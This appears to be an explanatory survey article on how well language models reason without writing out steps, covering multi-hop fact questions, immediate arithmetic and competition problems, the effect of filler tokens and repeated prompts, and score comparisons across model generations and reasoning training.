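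Small models may fail at even the simplest two-hop questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), part of a series of controlled experiments on models that the researchers train themselves, tests a two-hop question that takes seven short sentences. Three sentences give people's birth years, three more each name somebody born in the same year as one of those people, and the last is the question. Guessing would give 33.3%. Transformers with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text, got about 50%, and most of that advantage over guessing vanished when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. The transformer design makes this kind of chaining possible, but a model also has to learn it, and much larger models have evidently done so.

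### The objection about templates

An obvious weakness of Greenblatt's dataset, which he acknowledges, is that its questions come from a modest number of templates. Nearly every chain passes through a number, and the same lists of elements, states and prizes recur. A model that had memorised those lists unusually well would score highly without being much better at chaining in general. The earlier finding that Gemini's lead over Opus 4 nearly vanished on better-known facts also suggests that memorisation affects scores. The worked examples in the prompt add to the problem by showing the model what sort of chain to expect.

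Results also vary within a single template. Gemini correctly gave the motto of the state whose position in the order of joining the Union is the atomic number of selenium, but it failed when the element was rhodium or cadmium. Greenblatt looked through ten successes and ten failures on three-hop questions and found no strong pattern. If the model had learned a trick for each template, one would expect it to succeed or fail on whole templates.

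*ImplicitHop* is better evidence, because its 30 relations have little in common with Greenblatt's lists. Its scores on two hops from memory, 37–64%, are in the same range as those of his best models, and scores also collapse by four hops. The comparison is loose, because the paper tested different models and has weaker protection against shortcuts than Yang and colleagues' work. Detkov and colleagues drop a chain if Wikidata directly links two entities that are not neighbours in it, but two things can appear together in many documents without such a link. Their own example asks for the year the director of *Jaws* was born, and any long article about the film might mention when Steven Spielberg was born. Models may therefore have recalled some of the two-hop answers whole. The lower scores on longer chains are harder to dismiss, because shortcuts can only raise scores.

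The four-hop limit also reflected the models available in January 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, a contributor to LessWrong wrote 24 questions by hand and told the model to give its answer on the first token. The service reported no hidden reasoning on any attempt. One group of questions shortens a long chain one step at a time. In the shortest version, the model has to recall which inventor gave his name to Belgrade's airport, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right in all 20 attempts, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 30%. Astra's accuracy fell to 70% when the question described Belgrade only as the capital farthest down the Danube. It fell to 62% when the Danube was in turn described as the longest river through Ulm, and to 20% when Ulm was described as Einstein's birthplace.

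The set is tiny, the author chose the questions, and a score from 20 attempts can easily be ten or twenty points off. But the questions are worded differently from Greenblatt's, and the author had just made many of them up, so practised templates or memorised answers probably don't explain the results. The steps also differ in difficulty. Einstein's birth in Ulm is common knowledge, but that step lowered Astra's score more than any other in the chain.

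## Arithmetic and competition mathematics answered at once

When a model misses a question about Einstein's birthplace, the tester can't be sure whether it failed to connect the facts or had trouble recalling one of them. Arithmetic removes most of that doubt because a problem contains everything the model needs except the rules of arithmetic. A program can also generate as many new problems as the tester wants, and the tester can count how many steps must be done in sequence.

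### Two sets of problems

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, December 2025) uses two sets of problems. The first contains 3,000 program-generated arithmetic expressions, each combining six to eight whole numbers between −99 and 99 with five to seven operations. The second is the collection of 907 mostly easy competition problems described earlier. About 40 of these come from a contest held after Opus 4.5's training data ended. The model's success rate depended on difficulty in much the same way on these problems as on the rest, which is some evidence that it was not relying on memorised answers, though 40 problems is a small sample.

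With ten solved problems in the prompt and no written steps, Opus 4.5 got 46% of the arithmetic expressions and 45% of the competition problems right. These prompts did not repeat the problem or add filler text, either of which raises both scores. When Opus 4.5 could write out its reasoning, it solved 90.6% of the competition problems, so it had the mathematical knowledge for most of those it missed without written steps.

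One of the generated expressions is:

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

The sign // means dividing and rounding down to a whole number. The network can work out 77 − −56 separately, but every other operation has to wait for the one before:

1. −35 × 23 = −805, and separately 77 − −56 = 133
2. −805 // 30 = −27
3. −27 × −68 = 1,836
4. −65 − 1,836 = −1,901
5. 133 − −1,901 = 2,034

The expression has six operations, and its longest chain of dependent steps is five. A model can also get it wrong for a reason unrelated to the length of the chain. Dividing −805 by 30 gives about −26.8, which rounds down to −27, but a model that drops the fraction gets −26 and a final answer of 1,966.

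The number of operations is only a loose guide to the length of the chain. Seven operations make a chain of seven steps if each feeds the next, but only three steps if the brackets split them evenly, because the network can then do four at once, then two, then the last. Opus 4.5's 46% is therefore an average over problems with chains of quite different lengths.

Competition problems are harder to count. One of Greenblatt's examples gives two angles of a triangle through sin A = 3/5 and cos B = 5/13. The solver must write cos C as a fraction in lowest terms and multiply its top by its bottom. The formula is cos C = sin A × sin B − cos A × cos B, and the rest is calculation:

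1. cos A = 4/5 and sin B = 12/13
2. 3 × 12 = 36, 4 × 5 = 20 and 5 × 13 = 65
3. 36 − 20 = 16, so cos C = 16/65
4. 16 × 65 = 1,040

Once the model has the formula, the problem takes four steps. The model may be able to skip the first, because triangles with sides 3, 4, 5 and 5, 12, 13 are common in textbooks. Opus 4.5 got this problem wrong, but it correctly answered how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, which takes three multiplications (7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105). However, 105 is also the answer to a standard counting question, so the model may not have needed to multiply.

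### How far immediate multiplication reaches

Multi-digit multiplication is an older test. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 got 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right and ChatGPT 55%, and that scores fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew. They drew each calculation as a graph, with an arrow from every intermediate result to the operations that use it. The longest path, which they call reasoning depth, corresponds to the chains counted above. They concluded from these results and a mathematical argument about accumulating errors that transformers might be inherently limited on problems with many dependent steps.

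The limit has since risen. In July 2026, Baherwani and colleagues reported that most models solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without written steps, but even frontier models could not do five-digit multiplication. They therefore used four-digit numbers for their main test, on which 13 models scored between 31.5% and 99.3%.

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, propose a simple measure of how hard a multiplication is. They multiply the total number of digits in the two numbers by the number of digits that are not zero. For 47 × 36 this gives 4 × 4 = 16. It gives 36 for two three-digit numbers without zeros, 64 for four-digit numbers and 100 for five-digit numbers. In their tests, accuracy often came close to zero once the measure passed 100. Their aim was to compare typed, pictured and spoken problems, so their scores are not no-CoT scores,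 but they also give a useful formula for how errors would build up if a model made them at random:

P(correct) = (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

Here p is the chance of an error in one elementary operation and N is the number of operations. If their measure stands in for N, a model that gets 90% of three-digit problems right should get about 83% of four-digit and 75% of five-digit problems right. Baherwani and colleagues instead found that models could not solve five-digit problems. The measure is rough, but random errors at a constant rate don't seem to explain such a steep drop. Either the network lacks the capacity for the calculation, or it has had little practice with numbers of that length.

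Small models reach their limit much sooner. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five of them a bare prompt such as "47 × 36 =" and allowed at most ten tokens of output. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of two-digit multiplications right, 2.6% of three-digit ones and 0.8% of those with one three-digit and one four-digit number. Multiplications that needed more carrying went wrong more often.

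The wrong answers still contained much of the right calculation, but scoring only exact answers gives no credit for it. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When the model got the tens digit wrong, that digit was still correctly even or odd 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. This pattern was weaker in the other Qwen models and absent in Gemma and Llama, so it may reflect how the Qwen family represents numbers.

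### Wide calculations and deep ones

Baherwani and colleagues also tested their 13 models on 1,000 expressions like Greenblatt's, with ten worked examples and no written steps. Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%, almost the same as in Greenblatt's test. Twelve of the 13 models did better on the four-digit multiplications than on the expressions, some by a wide margin.

| Model | Expressions with 5–7 operations | Four-digit multiplication |
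|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 99.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 98.5% |

Models do better on the multiplications than on the expressions, even though the multiplications take more calculation. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by the school method takes 16 single-digit products, which then have to be added with carries. None of these products depends on another, so a network can find them all in the same layers. Most of the calculation in an expression has to happen in order. The gap is what one would expect if transformers can do many calculations in parallel but few in sequence.

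Part of the gap may come from how models write their answers. The product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits, which many models write over several tokens, with a forward pass for each. The model can estimate the first digits from the leading digits of the two numbers, and the last digit depends only on their last digits. In the expression above, even the first digit of 2,034 depends on the whole chain. Multi-digit multiplication is therefore not quite a single-pass test, even when the model writes only the answer.

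The scores also depend on who runs the model. The table's figures come from models accessed through OpenRouter. When the researchers ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines, its score fell to 90.6% on the multiplications and 0.9% on the expressions. They warn against using the results to rank models.

GPT-5.5's near-perfect scores are the hardest to interpret. GPT-5.2, an earlier model from the same company, solved fewer than a quarter of the expressions. The researchers could not prefill GPT-5.5's replies to prevent written steps, so they discarded any reply that contained them, which can inflate a score. They seem to have discarded few, because the margin of error they report for GPT-5.5 matches a sample of close to 1,000 replies. The remaining explanations are reasoning that the service did not show, heavy training on similar problems, and a real jump in ability. If the jump is real, expressions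 of this length are too easy to measure the limit of the best models.

### New problems of a familiar kind

Generated problems protect a test against memorised answers better when there are more possible problems. There are about 12 quadrillion ways to choose seven numbers between −99 and 99, before any operations are added, so no model can have seen more than a tiny share of the possible expressions. But there are only 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so a developer could train a model on every one of those multiplications.

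Training on part of such a set already has a large effect. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications with their answers. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on and failed on larger ones. The partial calculations needed for the problems it got right had also appeared more often in training than those for the problems it got wrong. The sharp drop in accuracy between four and five digits may therefore reflect where developers stopped supplying practice problems rather than how much sequential work the layers can do.

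Networks with two to 12 layers stayed below 1% accuracy on four-digit multiplication under standard training, according to UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) attributes this to the training method, which does not lead the network to connect digits that are far apart in the text.

Models can also get arithmetic on long numbers wrong because they misalign the digits. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. The reasoning models could still think first, so this was not strictly a no-CoT test. Accuracy still fell with length, and in 87.9% of its errors, Claude Opus 4.1 had either misaligned the numbers or slipped on a carry in a column that added up to nine or ten. When Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned the numbers, they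 were most often off by exactly three places, probably because their tokens can hold several digits. Greenblatt's expressions largely avoid misalignment because they start from numbers of one or two digits.

### When calculation hides the reasoning

A model that sets up a competition problem correctly but gets the last multiplication wrong receives the same mark as one that could not set it up at all. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested setting up problems and calculating answers separately, using school word problems and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The researchers asked for her pay and, separately, for the value of 12 × (50/60) without the story. In two other versions, the model only had to write the expression, once with numbers and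 once with letters in their place.

Without written reasoning, the models made fewer mistakes when writing the expression than when calculating its value. Written steps helped mainly with the calculation, raising average accuracy across the four models compared by 58.7 percentage points on pure calculation, 17.6 points on writing the expression with numbers and 6.7 points on writing it with letters. On this evidence, a model that scores low on word problems without written reasoning has often understood the question but is weak at arithmetic.

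A model that writes "12 × (50/60)" does so over several forward passes, so the expression is a kind of written step. The result shows that models need little extra writing to set up a problem, but not that they can hold the whole set-up in their activations. Cheng and colleagues looked for that ability inside the networks, using problems of only one or two operations because models often fail longer ones in a single pass. Llama 3 8B set up and then solved these short problems without writing anything down, with the choice between adding and subtracting emerging around layers 13 and 14 and the calculation following at about layer 18.

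Greenblatt accepts that arithmetic may be what limits models on the competition problems too, including those that people find hard for other reasons. But the competition problems and the arithmetic expressions don't measure quite the same thing. Opus 4.5 scores about the same on both, while DeepSeek V3 solved 28% of the competition problems and 17% of the expressions, and Qwen3-235B solved 32% and 16%. Some competition problems also involve very little calculation. One asks how many three-digit multiples of 11 read the same backwards as forwards. There are eight, from 121 to 979, and finding them mostly means going through the possible first digits and keeping count. Opus 4.5 got it wrong, even with the problem pasted into the prompt five times.

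## Meaningless extra text that improves the answer

Repeating a problem several times in the prompt usually helps recent models, although the copies add no information. A model that must answer immediately also often does better when filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, come between the question and the answer. Until late 2025, published experiments suggested that ordinary language models did not benefit from such text.

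### Dots that did nothing

A model that writes out its reasoning runs many more forward passes before it answers, so the benefit might come from the extra computation rather than the words. Researchers at Anthropic tested this explanation in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter chat model with strings of "..." on eight multiple-choice tests. The longest string for each question was as long as the longest of 100 chains of thought the model had written for it. The dots did not raise accuracy at any length, and on some tests accuracy fell slightly.

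Most of these tests left little room for improvement, since on seven of them even written reasoning added less than five points or lowered the score. The exception was a set of algebra problems, where written reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% and dots had no effect. Most of the evidence that dots do not help therefore comes from that set.

The failure could have come from a limit of the transformer design or from models not having learned the skill. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) ruled out a design limit in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. They trained small four-layer transformers on a puzzle that lists short groups of digits and asks whether any three groups add up to a multiple of ten in every position. The answer is yes for 05, 75, 22 and 13, because 75, 22 and 13 give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. With twelve groups, networks that answered at once got 66%, which is close to guessing,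 even after five times as many rounds of training. Networks given a row of dots before the answer got 100%.

The networks learned to use the dots from training material in which half the examples contained dots and the other half contained written working that listed the sum of every pair of groups. None of those sums depends on another, so a network can compute each one at a different dot. Networks trained on dots alone scored about 71%, no better than without dots. When the written working was more like a person's, with later steps depending on earlier ones, the networks failed to carry the skill over to dots in eight of nine training runs.

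General training can also teach a network to use blank positions. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) added a special "pause" token to a model with a billion parameters. They scattered it through a tenth of the positions in the pretraining text and put 10 or 50 copies after each question in fine-tuning. The model improved on eight of nine tasks, though on school mathematics problems it rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. When the pauses appeared only in fine-tuning, the gains were fewer and smaller, and adding rows of periods to an ordinary model's prompt made no difference. Goyal and colleagues suspected that ordinary pretraining teaches a model to answer quickly.

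Pfau and colleagues nevertheless expected large models to start using filler if ordinary text contained enough problems that split into parallel parts and also taught parallel ways of solving them. Arithmetic turned out to show the effect clearly in large models, although Pfau and colleagues had doubted that adding whole numbers would be rich enough to do so.

### Gains without special training

In December 2025 Greenblatt reported, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, that many existing models benefit from extra text without further training. On his generated arithmetic expressions, Opus 4.5 got 46.2% right when the problem appeared once, 55.1% when it appeared twice, 60.4% when it appeared ten times and 59.9% when it appeared forty times. On the competition problems, five copies raised its score from 45.2% to 51.2%. The content of the filler hardly mattered on those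 problems. Opus 4.5 scored 51% when the filler was counting to 300, 50% when it was a row of dots and 51% when it was 300 words of "lorem ipsum" dummy text.

Other models varied a good deal on the competition problems:

| Model | Problem once | Problem five times | Counting to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
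| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 20.9% | 26.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.3% | 20.4% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 19.2% | 21.9% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.5% | 16.9% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained nothing, so the reversal since 2023 seems to come from the models and not from a better test. Newer models don't always benefit, however, as GPT-5.1 gained nothing either. Greenblatt names Opus 3, from early 2024, as the first model with a measurable gain, but the evidence for this is weak. A difference as large as its 2.7 points would occur by chance about once in 64 tries, and he tested 21 models. The gain of Sonnet 3.5, released a few months later, is far too large and consistent to be luck.

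Too much filler can lower accuracy. Counting to 1,000 lowered GPT-4.1's score on the arithmetic problems from 15.8% to 11.0%. Gemini 3 Pro's score on the same problems rose from 53.2% to 68.3% with ten copies of the problem but fell to 31.8% with counting to 100. That fall may be because Greenblatt marked any Gemini reply that included reasoning as wrong, and some prompts triggered such replies much more often.

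The gains on chained facts were proportionally larger. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, filler text that counted to 300 nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions. It also raised Opus 4's score from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions, but only from 5% to 7% on three-hop questions.

### Open models, and dots that the model writes itself

Greenblatt's mathematics results left open whether filler text helped with anything except arithmetic. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested four kinds of task on two models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Each prompt included five worked examples that also contained filler.

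| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a recalled one | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Add two recalled atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Name one letter of a recalled word | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The letter task involves almost no arithmetic. One question asks for the last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state, so the model must recall Chandigarh and answer "h". Filler improves results on this task too, so its benefit is probably not limited to arithmetic.

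The equations produced the largest gain. Each prompt gives values to a few nonsense variables, defines others in terms of them, and asks for a quantity that depends on one of the defined variables. In one example *bec* is 50, *cad* is twice *bec* minus 21, and the question asks for twice *cad* minus 29. The model has to get from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, while ignoring variables that have nothing to do with the question. (Kimi K2 got an easier version with smaller constants, so the two columns are not comparable on this task.)

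Filler also turns some right answers wrong, which the averages don't show. On the sums of two atomic numbers, a counting sequence turned about 9% of DeepSeek V3's answers from wrong to right, but the model's overall gain was small, so a fair number of answers must have gone from right to wrong. Qwen 3 480B, a model of comparable scale, improved from 43% to 47% on the letters and not at all on the addition.

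DeepSeek V3's results also show how much the effect of extra text depends on the choice of problem. In Greenblatt's test, neither ten copies of the problem nor counting to 100 reliably changed its score on the arithmetic expressions, which stayed between 16.7% and 18.0%. A tester who used only those expressions would have concluded that the model can't use filler.

A model can also write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues showed Kimi K2.5, a model with reasoning training, examples of answers that began with filler and told it not to reason in words. It wrote the filler before answering in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 numbers. Leaving out the other attempts may have skewed these scores a little, but the gains are about as large as those from filler that the testers wrote.

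### More room but no more layers

Extra text helps because each token adds a row of activations. A row can use only earlier rows, so only a few rows at the end can use the whole question. Filler adds more rows that can do this. When the question asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, one filler row can retrieve 74 while another retrieves 6, and the row that produces the answer can use both.

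If this account is right, filler placed before the question should not help, because the model's computation on the filler can't use a question that comes later. Brauer and colleagues tested this arrangement, and the filler did not help on their tasks.

As with the tables of facts, each word of a second copy of the problem can draw on the whole first copy. The second copy also indicates what to work on at each position, which a dot does not. That may be why repeats tend to work better than filler in weaker models, such as Qwen3-235B in the table above, and about as well as filler in Opus 4 and Opus 4.5.

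None of this lengthens the chain of steps that a network can carry out one after another. Goyal and colleagues put the difference in terms of width and depth. For a question of K tokens and a network of L layers, M extra tokens give:

- with filler: K + M rows in each layer, and a depth of L
- with written reasoning: K + M rows in each layer, and a depth of up to about M × L

Adding 100 filler tokens to a 50-token question triples the number of token positions to 150, but in a 28-layer network the answer still passes through only 28 layers. A hundred tokens of written reasoning could in principle chain about 2,800 layers, because each token can carry a result back to the first layer. The dots that Kimi K2.5 writes for itself do pass through the output, but they are the same whatever the network has just computed, so they carry no result forward.

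Theory supports the distinction, at least for idealised networks. A standard hard problem for transformers is parity, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* proves that parity is hard for a simplified transformer whose attention picks out a single earlier position.

The 2025 paper compares written steps with dots alone as ways of helping such a network. The text needed for written steps grows linearly with the length of the string, but the number of dots has to grow faster than any fixed power of that length, which soon becomes impractical.

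Given this, the gains on the equations seem odd, because those problems are chains of four dependent steps. But DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of them without filler, so the chain evidently fits within its layers. It may struggle instead to keep several quantities apart. Another of Greenblatt's readers suggested that a model has trouble holding, say, a = 0.5 and b = 0.5 in a single row without mixing them up, and extra rows would ease that problem. If so, filler should improve accuracy on chains that already fit and do little for longer ones. Consistent with this, Gemini 3 Pro stayed at or near chance on four hops even with filler.

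### Whether the text only changes how the model takes the prompt

A simpler explanation is that models are sensitive to wording, and a long, odd prompt makes them treat the question as one where a correct answer matters. A reader raised this with Greenblatt, who pointed to the prompt comparison described earlier, in which Opus 4.5 improved only when the prompt actually contained the numbers, whatever it called them.

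That rules out the announcement as the cause for one model and one set of problems, but the numbers themselves could still be a cue. The second copy alone produced 9 points of Opus 4.5's 14-point gain on the arithmetic, and either a cue or extra room to compute could make the gains level off that quickly.

The position of the filler is better evidence, because we might expect a cue to be careful to work before the question as well as after it. Brauer and colleagues also copied the activations at the filler positions from one problem into another, and the model's output shifted towards the answer to the first problem. This suggests that the activations held information specific to the first problem, which a general cue would not provide.

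The results with scrambled filler don't fully fit either explanation. When the numbers or letters were out of order, DeepSeek V3 scored about ten points lower on the simplest sums than with ordered filler, but still higher than with no filler. If only the number of rows mattered, the order would make no difference. The network may use some of its capacity on text that it can't predict.

Cueing may still explain part of the gain in some tests. In the test that required adding two recalled numbers, copies of the question almost completely made up for missing worked examples. Worked examples mainly show a model what kind of answer to give, so the copies may have partly done the same.

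Greenblatt first described the effect as very basic "meta-cognition", because the model has to choose what to work on at positions where the text gives no hint. Readers objected that the model might be attempting the same problem in several ways at once, which would raise its chance of a correct answer without it having to control what it works on. He agreed that this was possible and that he should have used a different word.

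## Results across model generations, and the effect of reasoning training

Extra text raised Opus 4.5's score on the arithmetic expressions by about 14 points. With no extra text for either model, Opus 4.5 scored 40 points higher than GPT-3.5 on those expressions. Most of the improvement in immediate answers therefore comes from changes in the models. Their developers publish little about these changes, so outsiders have to infer the causes by comparing models that differ in a known way, such as size, release date or reasoning training.

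### The scores model by model

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* has the widest comparison under one method, covering 21 models. The scores below come from prompts with worked examples but no filler or repeats. The arithmetic scores are based on 600 of the 3,000 generated expressions. Opus 4.5 gets 46.8% on this subset and 46.2% on the full set.

| Model | First release | Arithmetic expressions | Competition problems |
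|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 10.5% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 15.8% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 15.7% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 25.0% | 27.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | 5.3% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | not tested | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | not tested | 20.9% |
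| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | October 2024 | not tested | 21.2% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | November 2024 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | not tested | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 28.3% | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 44.0% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 36.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 12.5% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 46.8% | 45.2% |
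| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 43.2% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53.2% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 16.7% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 16.2% | 31.6% |

With 600 problems, chance alone can move an arithmetic score by three or four points either way, so small differences between neighbouring models mean little.

OpenAI models' scores rose in two stages. GPT-4o solved more than twice as many expressions as GPT-3.5. Scores then barely changed for a year and a half. GPT-4.1 solved 95 of the 600 expressions and GPT-5.1 solved 94. GPT-5.2, released a month after GPT-5.1, solved 150. Scores on the competition problems followed the same pattern.

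Release date predicts very little about how models from different companies compare. Opus 4 came out six months before GPT-5.1 and solved almost three times as many expressions. Within one company's line of similar models, newer models usually do better, but the gains are uneven. Sonnet gained less than three points on the competition problems from version 3.5 to 3.7, then seven more with Sonnet 4.

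Some studies express no-CoT ability as the time a person would need to solve the same problems, but those estimates are separate from these accuracy scores.

### Size, date and training data

Anthropic sells its models in three tiers, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. It doesn't publish their sizes, but the prices suggest that Haiku is the smallest and Opus the largest. All three 4.5 models came out within about two months, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of size. On the arithmetic problems, Haiku 4.5 scored 12.5%, Sonnet 4.5 36.8% and Opus 4.5 46.8%. Opus 4 also beat the later Sonnet 4.5 on both sets of problems, though by only two points on the competition problems.

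Size matters less when comparing models released further apart. Haiku 4.5 scored five points higher on the competition problems than Opus 3, which was the largest Claude model when it was released 19 months earlier. GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4 on both sets, although it was much cheaper to run, which suggests a smaller network.

Developers of open models do publish sizes, but size explains little of the difference in results between models from different developers. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token. Qwen3-235B has about a third as many in total, with 22 billion active. The two models score about the same on the arithmetic, and Qwen3 scores slightly higher on the competition problems.

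Training data probably explains some of the remaining differences between models. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 score about the same on the generated expressions (15.8% and 16.7%), but DeepSeek V3 is eight points ahead on the competition problems. Haiku 4.5 is behind GPT-5.1 on the expressions and ahead of it on the competition problems. These differences in ranking suggest that the two tests don't measure a single mathematical ability. DeepSeek, Qwen and the newer Claude models may have trained on more mathematics, which would make the standard techniques for competition problems easier to recall. Their training data may also have included more of these problems or similar ones. The generated expressions avoid this second issue, so they are a safer basis for comparing companies.

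Added layers probably aren't the main reason newer models score higher. As Sheffield and colleagues found, depth has grown slowly across models with public weights, yet the best immediate arithmetic score rose about fivefold between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Unless the closed models are much deeper than the open ones, newer models must be using a similar number of layers more effectively. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that better text predictors also reason better without writing out their steps, which is consistent with this because it links the ability to pretraining in general.

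### Chains of facts

On Greenblatt's chained questions, the improvement since GPT-4 is about as large as on arithmetic.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

These are each model's best scores from three kinds of prompt (filler, five copies of the question, or neither), so they are somewhat higher than unaided scores. GPT-4's three-hop score is no better than guessing.

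Opus 4 did better than Opus 4.5 on these questions, although Opus 4.5 was ahead by eight points on the competition problems and three on the arithmetic. One possible reason is that Opus 4 is the larger network. Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 at a third of its predecessor's price per token, which would be consistent with a smaller, better-trained model. Smaller networks tend to store fewer facts, or to store them in ways that make them harder to recall, and a two-hop question is hard for a model that can recall its facts only in late layers. Arithmetic doesn't require stored facts about prize winners or American states, so better training could make up for the smaller size there. Anthropic has not published the information needed to check this explanation.

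Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 correctly answered the easier of Leo Gao's two questions, the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, every time when given ten worked examples or five copies of the question. Models therefore had this basic skill by May 2025, more than half a year before Gao's deadline.

### Newer models

All 21 models in the mathematics comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The expressions that Baherwani and colleagues used seem about as hard as Greenblatt's, since GPT-5.2 scored 23.2% on theirs and 25.0% on his. If so, GPT-5.5's score of 99.8% is more than 75 points above GPT-5.2's, a far larger gain than all of OpenAI's earlier ones combined, which is one more reason to be cautious about that score.

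The evidence on Astra comes from the 24 handwritten questions described earlier. Their author estimates that Astra can do at most roughly four or five hops when at least one hop needs a fairly rare fact, and that GPT-5.6 Sol can do at most two or three. That would be a larger change in a year than the difference between GPT-4 and Opus 4, though the estimates rest on very few questions.

Astra's looped design may explain the result. The questions' author tentatively suggests that looping helps hidden reasoning more than the added depth alone would. In the example of John Lennon's wife, an ordinary network can fail if the layer that holds Lennon's marriage comes before the one that produces his name. A looped network goes through the marriage layer again on its next loop, with his name already in the activations. A loop can also carry forward an entire row of activations, whereas written reasoning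 has to fit each step into one token. If this is right, looping gets around the problem of storage order, which filler text cannot do at any length.

### Why reasoning training could help or harm

Most of the newer models have had reasoning training, which might weaken their ability to answer without writing out steps. A model that can write thousands of tokens does not need to do much in any single pass, and its reward is the same whether it takes ten small steps or two large ones. Training could therefore teach it to spread out work that it used to do in one pass.

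Reasoning training might also improve silent calculation, because written reasoning consists of many small immediate answers. When a model writes "−805 // 30 = −27", it computes "27" in a single forward pass, without writing any intermediate steps. A model that gets these calculations wrong will often get the final answer wrong and lose the reward, so reasoning training gives it a lot of practice at short silent calculations. It would probably help less with long ones, because the model can break those into written steps.

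A proper test of the effect of reasoning training would compare two copies of one pretrained network, one with that training and one without, on the same questions. Both would have to give only the answer. The available comparisons fall short of this in different ways.

### Before and after

Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 are the best pair of models with public weights for studying the effect of reasoning training. Moonshot AI makes both, but only K2.5 has had reinforcement learning for chains of thought. Brauer and colleagues asked both models to add two atomic numbers from memory and to solve the systems of equations with nonsense variables. They put an empty thinking block in K2.5's replies to stop it from reasoning in text.

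| Task | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two atomic numbers, no filler | 27% | 39% |
| Sum of two atomic numbers, with filler | 36% | 48% |
| System of equations, no filler | 18% | 31% |
| System of equations, with filler | 36% | 46% |

K2.5 scores 10 to 13 points higher than K2 throughout, far more than chance would produce with about a thousand problems per score. Filler helps both models by similar amounts. The intermediate results appear in K2.5's activations much as they do in K2's, and Brauer and colleagues conclude that reasoning training did not visibly change how the network represents the calculation. They tested this only with written reasoning suppressed, and leave open how the training affects a model's unwritten reasoning when it is free to write.

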